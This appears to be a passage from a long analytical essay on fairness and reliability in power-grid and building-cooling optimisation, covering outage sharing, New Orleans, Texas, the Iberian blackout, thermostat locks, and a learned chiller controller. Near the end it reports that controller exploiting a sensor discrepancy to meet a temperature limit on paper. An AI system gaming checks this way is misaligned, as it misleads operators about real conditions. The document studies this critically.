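When the penalty was weighted by past outages, the cuts spread more evenly across the map, with a price of fairness of about 0.07. The optimiser also switched off different lines, so choosing the lines first and then sharing the remaining power fairly would not have been enough. But the synthetic network has many generators and alternative routes, so it could lose many lines and still supply most customers. The price of fairness might be higher on a real grid with fewer of both. When Kody and colleagues gave fairness a larger weight, the results became erratic, which they attribute mainly to planning only one day ahead.

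Many newer methods still minimise the total. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) uses machine learning to reach shutoff decisions faster, but its objective is total lost load plus a small penalty for each line switched off. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have documented unequal effects of wildfire shutoffs on medically vulnerable people and low-income households. One response is to give vulnerable places more weight, as *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) does. *Fairly Wired* (2025) examines another, leximin division, which makes the worst-off customer as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on.

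### Fairness terms that reward needless outages

Penalising the range more than tripled the lost load. Kody and colleagues suspect that the solver cut power unnecessarily at some buses, because raising the smallest tally narrows the range just as well as lowering the largest.

Suppose storm damage forces a 30 MW cut in town A, but the grid could supply towns B and C in full. The controller minimises *β* times the total cut plus (1 − *β*) times the range, which is the difference between the largest and smallest cuts. Cutting one megawatt in both B and C adds 2*β* to the first term and subtracts 1 − *β* from the second. If *β* is below one third, this lowers the objective, so the controller continues until all three towns have lost 30 MW. The total cut rises from 30 to 90 MW with no benefit to town A.

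A fairness constraint can do the same. Here, the constraint of Sundar and colleagues with *ε* = 0.5 would force the controller to cut 6.4 MW in each of B and C. Part of the high price of fairness in their worst scenarios may therefore come from outages that helped nobody.

The problem arises because these measures can improve when somebody's outage grows. Penalties on the largest cut, on squared cuts or on repeated cuts never fall when an outage grows, so they don't reward the controller for blacking out a town that the grid could supply. Before using a fairness term, a designer can check for this problem by raising one town's outage and seeing whether the score ever improves.

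### Taking turns

Many utilities share outages by rotation, cutting power to one district for an hour or so and then moving to the next. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (Maqsood, Zhang and Corzine, 2018) compared rotation with an optimised schedule. The motivating case was Lahore, Pakistan, where the utility had announced 12 hours of cuts a day.

They simulated 30 zones over 30 days, and the cost of an outage depended on who suffered it. Factories preferred a few long outages to many short ones, because stopping and restarting machines is expensive. Households preferred short outages, which a backup battery can cover. Commercial zones had by far the highest cost per hour. Giving every zone one-hour outages in turn cost 465,640 units, while the optimised schedule cost 360,210, so taking turns cost 29 per cent more. (Maqsood and colleagues call this a 29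 per cent reduction, but measured from the cost of taking turns, the saving is 23 per cent.)

The optimised schedule minimised the total while limiting the difference in cost between neighbouring zones to 500 units. Without that limit, the gap would be at least as large. Rotation equalised the hours without power but not the harm, because an hour without power cost a shop far more than it cost a household.

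Rotation can also work badly when the problem is an overloaded line. If towns A, B and C took turns providing all the relief, they would lose 30, 50 and 60 MW respectively over three emergencies. The total of 140 MW is more than the 129 MW they would lose under equal sharing, and town C would lose twice as much as town A.

### New Orleans, May 2025

On 25 May 2025, the New Orleans area had a problem like the one in the three-town example. Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) reported that there was enough power elsewhere on the grid but not enough capacity to bring it into the city. A tornado had knocked out one of the four major lines into the area, and many power plants were also down. MISO, the regional grid operator, found that losing one more large line could have started a cascade of failures, according to its presentation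 *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025). MISO ordered the utility Entergy to cut 500 MW and a neighbouring utility to cut 100 MW.

Entergy normally ranks local circuits by how critical their customers are to public safety, cuts the least critical first and rotates the outages. Its staff began that way, but after six minutes they had cut only 75 MW. According to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), operators of the high-voltage network then took over and chose the places where cuts would most relieve the overloaded line, while trying to cut as little load as possible. They ended the immediate danger 33 minutes after MISO's order and restored the last customers that night. About 100,000 Entergy customers lost power, over half of them in Orleans Parish, according to figures in Bayham's Louisiana *House Resolution No. 257* (2025).

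The staff relied on engineering judgement as well as computer models, so an optimiser wasn't acting alone. But under time pressure they pursued the same aim as the minimum load shedding problem, and set aside the procedures that protect critical customers and share outages. One event can't show that the same neighbourhoods would lose power every time.

Entergy wants MISO to name suitable substations in future orders and to state how much a cut at each would relieve the line (the figures of 1, 0.6 and 0.5 in the example). Local staff could then more easily weigh relief against criticality and past outages while still meeting the deadline.

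### Texas, February 2021

The largest recent case of unequal outages in the United States happened during a winter storm in February 2021 and had little to do with optimisation. Frozen equipment and fuel shortages disabled much of the generation in Texas, and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, ordered power cuts to prevent a total collapse. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reported in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* that the cuts reached 20,000 MW and lasted over 70 hours. Cuts in ERCOT's area during a cold spell ten years earlier had lasted less than seven and a half hours.

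ERCOT told each utility to make a proportional cut, and the utilities planned to rotate it among circuits every 15 to 30 minutes, as the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* recounts. These were fixed rules, not a search for the towns whose outages would keep the total lowest. They should have shared the burden, but they failed largely because the cuts were too big and too long. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) adds that operators even had to use circuits they normally hold back for automatic emergency cuts.

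Exemptions for critical sites made rotation even harder. Suppose a city draws 1,000 MW, of which 600 MW flows through circuits that are exempt because they also serve hospitals, fire stations or waterworks. If the utility must cut 100 MW, it can rotate the cut so that each of the other circuits is off a quarter of the time. If it must cut 400 MW, it has to keep all of them off the whole time.

Something close to this happened in Austin. On the first day, the city's utility had already switched off every circuit except those near essential facilities, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Austin Energy Says Those Without Power Could Stay That Way Through Tonight* (2021). Its general manager told the Austin Monitor that rotating the cuts at that point would have endangered hospitals. KUT (2021), a local radio station, reported that many residents were cold for days while neighbourhoods on critical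 circuits never lost power. The exemptions acted as a constraint that protected hospitals and any household on the same circuit. Yet the utilities' lists of critical sites omitted many gas facilities that supplied power stations, so some cuts may have reduced generation further.

Across the state, exemptions explain much less of the pattern. In *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, Shah and colleagues (2023) used satellite images of night-time light to find areas that went dark. They compared four storm nights with the previous 13 months, corrected for cloud, moonlight and snow, and matched the results to census areas that typically have fewer than 2,000 residents. In Austin, the estimates agreed closely with the utility's counts.

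In predominantly white areas, 18 to 19 per cent of people lost power, compared with 33 per cent in areas with the largest minority populations. The share varied little by income, from 22 to 24 per cent. Having a critical facility in an area lowered the odds of an outage by only 16 per cent, too little to explain the racial gap. An early analysis that UMass Amherst publicised had put the risk in minority areas at four times that in white areas, but the 2023 paper puts the ratio at 1.5 to 3.

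Shah and colleagues suggest that local equipment damage, past investment and the utilities' choices of circuits may all have contributed, but they make no causal claim because their data can't separate these causes. The evidence for Harris County, which includes most of Houston, is also mixed. Shah and colleagues saw no clear pattern on their map of the county, but Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, found that low-income and minority groups there had more extensive and longer outages.

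Unequal outages can also arise before anyone decides whom to cut or reconnect. *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* used satellite data from 30 Atlantic storms and found disparities before repairs had begun. Unequal outages are therefore weak evidence that a particular optimiser is at fault. An investigator would also need to know which cuts the operator chose, which alternatives the network allowed and how much more power customers would have lost under those alternatives.

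The official inquiry recommended making it easier to rotate blackouts in Texas, according to FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*. One way would be to install more switches, so that a utility could keep a hospital supplied without also exempting every home on the same circuit.

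## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the cost of a safer margin

In New Orleans and Texas, operators kept the rest of the grid running by cutting off some customers. On 28 April 2025, automatic cuts in Spain and Portugal failed to save the rest of the grid, and both mainland grids collapsed within 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours, and the blackout disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

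A panel of 49 experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators found that the blackout had no single cause but resulted from many interacting factors. Their findings are in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. AI controllers played no part. The blackout is relevant to optimisation because the electricity market selects Spain's power stations by the price of their energy, without considering whether they help keep voltage steady.

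### Voltage and reactive power

Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment many times a second. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage.

Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a high-voltage line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs more as its current rises. A busy line therefore lowers the voltage, and a lightly loaded one raises it.

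The large spinning generators in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants can adjust their reactive power smoothly and automatically. Operators can also switch on shunt reactors, which are big coils that absorb reactive power. The inverters that connect solar and wind farms to the grid can adjust reactive power too, if the rules and the inverters' settings allow it. Voltage has to be controlled mostly locally, so a plant in northern Spain can do little to reduce high voltage in the south.

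### How Spain schedules its power stations

A market sets Spain's first electricity generation schedule for each day. Companies offer electricity at a price, and the market accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, then checks whether the grid could run safely on that schedule. If a line would overload, or an area would have too few plants to control its voltage, the operator orders some plants to start and others to cut back.

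These corrections are called technical restrictions, and users pay for them through their bills. Red Eléctrica puts their cost at €724 million in 2021 and €2,057 million in 2024, according to El Periódico's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones la 'operación reforzada' tras el apagón*.

On a sunny spring day, solar farms undercut gas plants on price, so the gas plants stay off unless the grid operator calls them back at extra cost. Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, suggests in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that the effort to integrate Europe's electricity markets may have drawn attention away from the physical operation of the grid.

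### From oscillation to collapse

Around noon on 28 April, wind and solar made up about 70 per cent of Spain's generation. Bialek counted ten conventional plants providing automatic voltage control, fewer than usual. Most of them were in the centre and north, while much of the wind and solar power came from the south-west.

At 12:03 and again at 12:19, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Bialek attributes the first episode to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant and the second to a well-known oscillation between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting ten 400-kilovolt (kV) lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

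The higher voltage was a side effect of the action that stopped the oscillations. It seemed acceptable at the time because the voltage was still within its limits.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects near Badajoz |
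| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the collapse is complete |

Protective relays disconnect a plant when the voltage gets high enough to damage equipment. But many of these plants were absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and set off more relays. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 MVAr just before it tripped. Each disconnection also reduced the power flowing on the lines, which raised the voltage further.

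Automatic load shedding could not break this loop because it starts when the frequency falls, and the frequency fell only after high voltage had disconnected many plants. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) divides the blackout into an initial stage of voltage failures and a later stage of frequency failures.

Cutting off customers also made the voltage problem worse. Their equipment had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried even less current. According to Bialek, this raised the voltage again and more plants disconnected. The panel found that the load-shedding scheme had worked as intended, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation.

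In the panel's simulations, a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Much higher inertia, the momentum of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the European grid. pv magazine reported that the panel lacked the data to establish why some of the plants disconnected.

### Missing limits and weak incentives

Before the blackout, voltage control meant keeping the 400 kV grid between 380 and 435 kV. Concepción Sánchez, Red Eléctrica's head of operations, told a parliamentary inquiry that the operator did not have to control how much the voltage moved within that range. The voltage could therefore swing repeatedly between 390 and 430 kV without breaching the limits.

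The upper limit was also too close to the point of disconnection. Spain allowed grid voltage to reach 435 kV, while most of Europe uses a ceiling of 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of 5 kV at most. Some plants' relays were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped. Albustami and Taha point out that relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which can be too high even when the voltage on the main grid is acceptable.

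Renewable plants had to keep a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW it generates. When the large plants cut 500 MW just after 12:32, they absorbed about 100 MVAr less, even though the voltage was already rising. No rule limited how fast the plants could change their output. Renewable energy associations quoted by Strategic Energy say that the law did not yet allow their members to help control voltage.

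Conventional plants had to control voltage by matching their reactive power to a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time, but several large generators missed this target. Missing it had no economic consequence, and the rules did not specify how quickly a plant should respond. Red Eléctrica also did not monitor in real time how far plants fell short of the reactive power it expected, according to Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores a Red Eléctrica y las grandes energéticas* (2026).

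Finally, staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the rest could have absorbed more reactive power. But staff needed time to decide and act, and the panel judged any manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds.

### The price of reinforced operation

On 30 April 2025, two days after the blackout, Red Eléctrica began what it calls reinforced operation. It now schedules more gas plants than the market selects, so that more generators are available to control voltage. El Español's *Red Eléctrica y el blindaje para evitar apagones* describes this as putting security ahead of economic efficiency. The gas plants also displace renewable power, and some of that power is wasted.

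Estimates of the extra cost differ by more than a factor of three. Red Eléctrica puts it at €783 million to August 2026 (€516 million in 2025 and €267 million in 2026). This figure counts only the scheduling that Red Eléctrica attributes to reinforced operation, so it depends on which plants the operator would have scheduled anyway.

Leal's *Los españoles han pagado 2.000 millones de euros desde el apagón* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy NERA that puts the extra cost since the blackout at €1,940 million. The electricity industry and the employers' federation CEOE attribute €2,680 million to reinforced operation, according to Economía Digital's *El sector eléctrico y CEOE critican un sobrecoste de 2.680 millones* (2026). The industry published its figure in July, before the other two, so different end dates can't explain the gap. The larger estimates must attribute much more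 of the rise in system costs to the operator's caution.

Sources also disagree about the total cost of technical restrictions. The higher figures in the table come from the energy analyst Joaquín Coronado.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Eléctrica | €2,057 million | €3,357 million | €1,300 million |
| Coronado | €2,523 million | €3,770 million | €1,247 million |

Coronado's totals are more than €400 million higher than the operator's in both years, so he probably includes items that the operator leaves out. But the increase is nearly the same in both series, and it is the more useful number for judging what changed after the blackout.

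Reinforced operation caused only part of that increase. By Red Eléctrica's figures, the cost of technical restrictions was already rising by about €440 million a year from 2021 to 2024. If that trend had continued, the 2025 cost would have been about €2,500 million, which is €860 million below the actual figure. The operator attributes €516 million of this difference to reinforced operation. The rest could reflect gas prices, growth in solar power or precautions that the operator classifies as routine. This rough check suggests that the operator's figure may be somewhat low and that a simple comparison with 2024 would overstate the cost of reinforced operation.

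The effect on household bills also depends on which costs are counted. Red Eléctrica says reinforced scheduling costs a household on the regulated tariff two cents a day if it uses 300 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Europa Press' *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste* (2026). That is about €0.60 a month. An observatory run by industry and consumer bodies puts the cost of all operating services at €22.23 per megawatt-hour, or about €6.70 a month for the same household. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the second includes ordinary technical restrictions, reserves and payments to factories that reduce their demand.

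The large electricity companies belong to the observatory, but they also receive much of this money. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calculates that generators received €4,350 million from technical restrictions and one type of reserve in the first ten months of 2026. In October, it insisted that it guarantees security at the lowest cost and does not create extra costs.

By then, the cost it attributes to reinforced operation had almost stopped growing. That cost was €267 million for 2026 up to August and still below €275 million at the end of October, while the total for technical restrictions rose from €3,100 million to nearly €4,000 million. Either other causes now account for almost all the cost, or some of the added caution has become part of normal scheduling.

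Spain has not settled how to divide the cost either. In November 2025 the government asked the regulator, CNMC, to change how users pay for reinforced operation, but a year later CNMC had made no progress, according to El Español's *Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (2026). Portugal already recovers part of these costs through network charges.

### The operator and the generators

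In June 2025, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed the power plants. It reported that one group of plants had disconnected when it should not have, and that others had failed to control voltage as the rules required. The operator maintained that it had scheduled enough plants, and explained that its calculations always assume every plant meets its obligations.

The generators can argue that the operator left itself very little margin. It had only ten conventional plants to control voltage, few of them in the south, and it did not check in real time what they delivered. Some plants also used the manufacturer's default settings, which the vague rules on response speed did little to prevent.

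The panel's findings support parts of both accounts, but its report was not meant to assign liability, which is CNMC's task. In April 2026, the regulator opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a possible "very serious" infringement in scheduling that day's mix of plants. It also opened 19 cases for "serious" infringements at plants owned by Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and other companies, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). CNMC stressed that the cases do not by themselves attribute the blackout to any of these companies.

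The number of cases has since grown to about fifty. CNMC expects to close them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). In early December 2026, it was preparing its first proposed fines, for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026).

### Voltage control from renewable plants

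Gas plants were the quickest way to widen the margin because they already existed and could control voltage. Using renewable plants instead could be cheaper, since many have suitable inverters and are running anyway. CNMC approved new rules for renewable plants to control voltage in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout, but plants first had to pass technical tests. By January 2026, 334 installations had applied, 77 had been tested and 35 had passed.

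Renewable plants began following the operator's real-time instructions on 17 March 2026. Many owners still had little reason to join. A solar farm can control voltage at night, but it then has to buy electricity from the grid and pay network charges on it. In its *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026), the regulator CNMC acknowledged that the existing payment might not cover these costs and revised the rates to attract more plants.

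The same resolution added a simpler option for plants that cannot receive real-time instructions. Under this option, they hold a fixed voltage or a fixed amount of reactive power, with no payment or penalties. CNMC concedes that the lack of penalties may weaken compliance, which was already a problem with the conventional plants before the blackout.

By the end of October, 15 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity, out of a possible 32.5 GW, had qualified to follow real-time instructions (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). CNMC had also found that the operator was scheduling fewer gas plants to solve voltage problems. But qualified plants do not necessarily provide the service all the time, and they have to be in the areas that need them.

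### Whether Spain gave up reliability to save money

Spain could probably have fixed several of the grid's weaknesses without making it much less efficient. It saved little by allowing badly set relays or by failing to check whether plants delivered the reactive power they were required to provide. Portugal already required renewable plants to help control voltage. Some improvements since the blackout also seem to have been cheap. CNMC (2026), relying on the operator's data, reports that sudden voltage swings became less common after Red Eléctrica obtained temporary changes to the scheduling rules in October 2025, and that no increase in costs had appeared by January.

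Each extra conventional plant kept on standby for voltage control costs money. Scheduling more of them in the south on 28 April would have raised costs and might have stopped the cascade. Nobody has shown that Red Eléctrica limited the number of plants to save money, and CNMC's case about that day's schedule is still open.

The operator has a financial reason to keep costs down. CNMC cut the operator's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 per cent because of its heavy use of gas plants and its forecasting errors, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). This kind of incentive discourages waste, but it also penalises an operator for buying a wider margin, unless the formula gives credit for the blackouts the margin prevents.

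Whether reinforced operation has been worth its price depends on how likely another blackout was without it. If a repeat cut off 30 GW for an average of eight hours, and each lost megawatt-hour cost users €10,000, the blackout would cost €2.4 billion. Red Eléctrica estimates that reinforced operation has cost about €590 million a year, in which case it breaks even if it prevents one such blackout every four years. At the industry's estimate of about €2.3 billion a year, it would have to prevent roughly one every year.

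Europe had gone more than 20 years without a blackout this severe, which makes both rates look high. But the past record may understate the danger in 2025, when Spain's voltage was already swinging more than the rules had anticipated. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a blackout, unlike in the earlier reserve example, where the chance of a failure was known to be one per cent an hour. The margin would be much easier to justify if it became cheaper. If costs continued at the pace of September and October 2026, when the operator's estimate rose by less than €8 million, reinforced operation would pay for itself by preventing one such blackout in 50 years.

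## Heating and cooling run for energy savings

Spain widened its safety margin by paying more power stations to run. A grid operator can also widen the margin by getting homes and offices to use less electricity when supply is tight. Air conditioning is an obvious target because it draws the most power on hot afternoons. A meter records the electricity saved but not the heat that people put up with.

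### Locked thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado lost control of their thermostats for hours while it was over 90°F (32°C) outside. They had joined AC Rewards, a demand response programme run by the utility Xcel Energy. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes a customer, Tony Talarico, who tried to turn up the cooling and found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Dozens of others complained on social media, and some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

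Xcel gave each household $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. In return, the company could adjust their thermostats on the hottest days. Customers could normally override the change, but the programme description quoted by TheBlaze included an exception: "On rare occasions, system emergencies may cause a control event that cannot be overridden." Xcel used this exception for the first time in the programme's six years because of an unexpected outage in Pueblo, on top of hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

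Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lock by noting that customers had chosen to join and agreed to give up some control. He called the result "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful to everyone on the grid. Talarico had not known a lock was possible.

A similar programme in San Antonio can save 128 MW by adjusting 150,000 thermostats, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. At that rate, Xcel's 22,000 thermostats may have saved roughly 19 MW. If the alternative was to black out other customers, Brattle's Texan survey can be used to estimate what that saving was worth. Each locked household's contribution was worth about $30 an hour at the survey's average for all customers, but only about $3.40 an hour at its figure for households. The $25 annual credit therefore equals the value of less than one hour or more than seven hours of that contribution, depending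 on who would otherwise have lost power.

The reports of 88°F are harder to assess because they come from social media posts, and Denver7 gave no thermostat readings to support them. A working air conditioner set to 79°F should keep the area around the thermostat near 79°F. In a house at 88°F, the air conditioner may have been too weak for the weather, or the hot room may have been far from the thermostat. Xcel's programme description also mentions running air conditioners for less time, which could let a house heat up past its setting. In each case, a limit on the thermostat setting would not have limited the temperature in the room.

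Thermostat readings could have answered part of this question, but readings from a hallway don't show how hot an upstairs bedroom gets, or whether the person in it is a healthy adult or someone whose illness makes heat dangerous. A utility that measures only megawatts can hardly distinguish an occupied house from an empty one. People who are at home all afternoon are likely to bear more of the heat than those who are out at work.

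### Overrides and voluntary requests

The right to override usually limits this harm. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 study in which up to 30 per cent of households in programmes like Xcel's overrode the change, and names discomfort as a leading cause. If the same share of Xcel's households had wanted to override, the lock would have stopped about 6,600 of them, probably including many of the people most affected by the heat. A lock also prevents the utility from learning about discomfort through overrides.

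An override protects only people who notice the change and know they can reverse it. In June 2021, a Houston family woke up sweating after an energy-saving programme raised their thermostat to 78°F. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, notes that the thermostat had come with a home security package and that the family didn't know they were in a programme. EnergyHub, which ran the programme, could raise settings by up to 4°F two to ten times a summer, and customers could opt out each time. Mulder rated the claim that Texan companies acted without permission as false, because customers had to accept the terms when they signed up. The family's case suggests that accepting the terms is weak evidence that a household knows what it has agreed to.

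A utility can also ask households to use less energy. On 30 January 2019, during extreme cold, a fire at a gas facility left Michigan close to a system-wide failure. The state sent a mobile phone alert that night asking households to turn their thermostats down to 65°F (18°C) or lower. Brewer and Crozier (2025), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, measured the response using data donated by owners of Ecobee smart thermostats. They compared the change in Michigan with the change in four neighbouring states, where households faced similar weather but received no request.

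Michigan households lowered their thermostat settings by 1.1°F on average, and their furnace fans ran about 6 per cent less. Earlier appeals by email and in the media had almost no effect, but many people responded within five minutes of the phone alert. Together with cuts by factories, the households' reductions were enough to prevent gas outages. People who donate their data may be more cooperative than most, so the average reduction across the state could have been smaller.

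Households could also respond to the request according to their circumstances. Those that normally kept their homes at 67 to 71°F cut about 30 per cent more than those at 63 to 65°F, which had less room to lower the temperature. A household with a sick child could ignore the alert. However, the utility can't know in advance how households will respond to a request, while a lock gives it a fairly predictable reduction at once.

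On a hot day in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) also asked its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. An enrolment page for Xcel's thermostat programme, on the site Greater Grid, still lists an incentive of $100 and $25 a year, and now includes a promise that customers can "opt out of any event, any time". That promise has no exception for emergencies, though the full terms may contain one.

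### A learned controller for chillers

A single controller can save more energy in a large building. Many large buildings cool their air with cold water from a chiller plant, which works much like a refrigerator. Pumps send the water through coils around the building, where it absorbs heat from the air and moisture condenses on the cold coils. The plant then cools the water again and releases the heat outdoors, often through cooling towers. Conventional software runs the plant with fixed rules that engineers wrote, such as when to start a second chiller.

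In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller at two sites with the building-management company Trane. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller's reward was the negative of the chiller plant's energy use and did not include comfort, so comfort and safety depended on constraints.

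Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings for the chillers, pumps and towers. It discarded any that broke one of 59 limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each remaining combination over the next 15 minutes, and whether it would break one of 24 limits on measured conditions such as water temperature. The controller kept a combination only if

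*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the networks' average prediction, *σ* is how far their predictions differ, *u* is the limit and *α* sets the amount of caution. Suppose the water may not exceed 45°F (7°C) and *α* is 1, the value used in the tests. If the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a spread of 0.5°F, the controller rejects the combination. A prediction of 44.4°F with the same spread passes.

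The controller usually chose the passing combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. About 5 per cent of the time, it tried a promising option with a less certain prediction, to learn from the result. If no combination passed, it returned control of the plant to the conventional software. Operators could switch the controller off at any time, and it switched off automatically after a serious breach of a limit. To protect the equipment, fixed rules set how many chillers ran and kept them from switching on and off more than once every two hours.

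Each test lasted three months, and the learned controller and the conventional software ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional software before the tests, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger.

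Some of these savings did not affect the occupants. The controller often ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, which let the chillers use less power and reduced total energy use. Other savings brought conditions closer to a limit. At times the controller kept the supply water as warm as it could within the 45°F maximum. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, which was used to check the limit, so the controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F to get a reading of 45°F at the main sensor. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been at 47°F while the records showed that it met the limit.

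Luo and colleagues conclude that occupants were as comfortable as before because the controller respected the building managers' limits. It stayed within them most of the time, about as often as the conventional software. But they report no survey of the occupants, and a controller can meet every limit and still make a building less comfortable than before. Warmer water, for example, usually removes less moisture from the air. The savings were also smallest in hot weather with high demand, when comfort was most at risk and the plant had little spare capacity.

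Managers had never had to list the limits so precisely before, and some limits conflicted or ruled out actions that the conventional software took routinely. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these during the project. The changes probably corrected real mistakes, but without evidence from occupants it is hard to tell a mistaken limit from one that was protecting somebody.

Few other field trials can fill the gap. Luo and colleagues cite earlier trials in a single office room, one floor of an office building, and the hot water systems of 20 houses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence for commercial cooling as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. According to the survey, the 13 per cent saving was at the mixed-use building and the 9 per cent saving was at the university. Both figures measure only energy.

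### How a comfort weight sets the temperature

Instead of relying only on limits, a designer can put comfort into the reward:

reward = −*E* − *wD*

Here *E* is energy use, *D* is a measure of discomfort and *w* is the weight on discomfort. Luo and colleagues considered such penalties for their limits but found it very hard to get specific values from the people involved.

For example, suppose the occupants of a flat prefer 74°F, and keeping it there takes 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) over a hot afternoon. Each degree warmer saves 2 kWh. If *x* is the number of degrees above 74°F, discomfort is *x*², and *w* is the weight on discomfort, the controller minimises 60 − 2*x* + *wx*². The minimum is at *x* = 1/*w*, so halving the weight doubles the departure from the preferred temperature.

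| Weight *w* | Temperature | Energy | Discomfort *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75°F | 58 kWh | 1 |
| 0.5 | 76°F | 56 kWh | 4 |
| 0.25 | 78°F | 52 kWh | 16 |
| 0.1 | 84°F | 40 kWh | 100 |

A manager who looked only at the energy column would prefer the last row. With a weight of zero, the controller would let the temperature rise until it reached a limit or the air conditioner was off. If the limit were 78°F, the controller would choose 78°F on every hot afternoon, even if the occupants would gladly pay for 75°F.

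The formula for discomfort also matters. If discomfort were *x* instead of *x*², the choice would be all or nothing, as it was when the designer priced outages in the reserve example. The controller would hold 74°F at any weight above 2 and let the flat heat up as far as possible at any weight below 2.

Who bears the discomfort also depends on where the designer measures it. Suppose the thermostat is in the hall and the bedroom is always 5°F hotter. With a weight of 0.25 and discomfort measured only in the hall, the controller keeps the hall at 78°F, which leaves the bedroom at 83°F. If the objective uses the average discomfort of the two rooms, the controller keeps the hall at 75.5°F and the bedroom is at 80.5°F, but energy use rises from 52 to 57 kWh.

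Many controllers minimise the electricity bill instead of energy use, which makes comfort depend on the price. Suppose the designer values discomfort at $0.10 × *x*². When electricity costs $0.20 per kWh, the controller lets the flat reach 76°F. When the price rises to $0.60 during a heatwave, it lets the flat reach 80°F. This is how demand response should work for people who don't mind some heat. But if heat harms an occupant four times as much as the designer assumed, the best temperature at the high price is only 75.5°F. The controller will still let the flat reach 80°F unless someone changes the weight.

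### The outdoor air that offices gave up

Building engineers faced the same choice decades before anyone used learned controllers. Bringing in outdoor air dilutes odours and pollutants, but heating or cooling that air takes energy. In the United States, the engineers' society ASHRAE publishes minimum ventilation rates in cubic feet per minute (cfm) for each person. A controller that minimises energy use will tend to supply only the minimum, so that rate largely determines the quality of the air occupants breathe.

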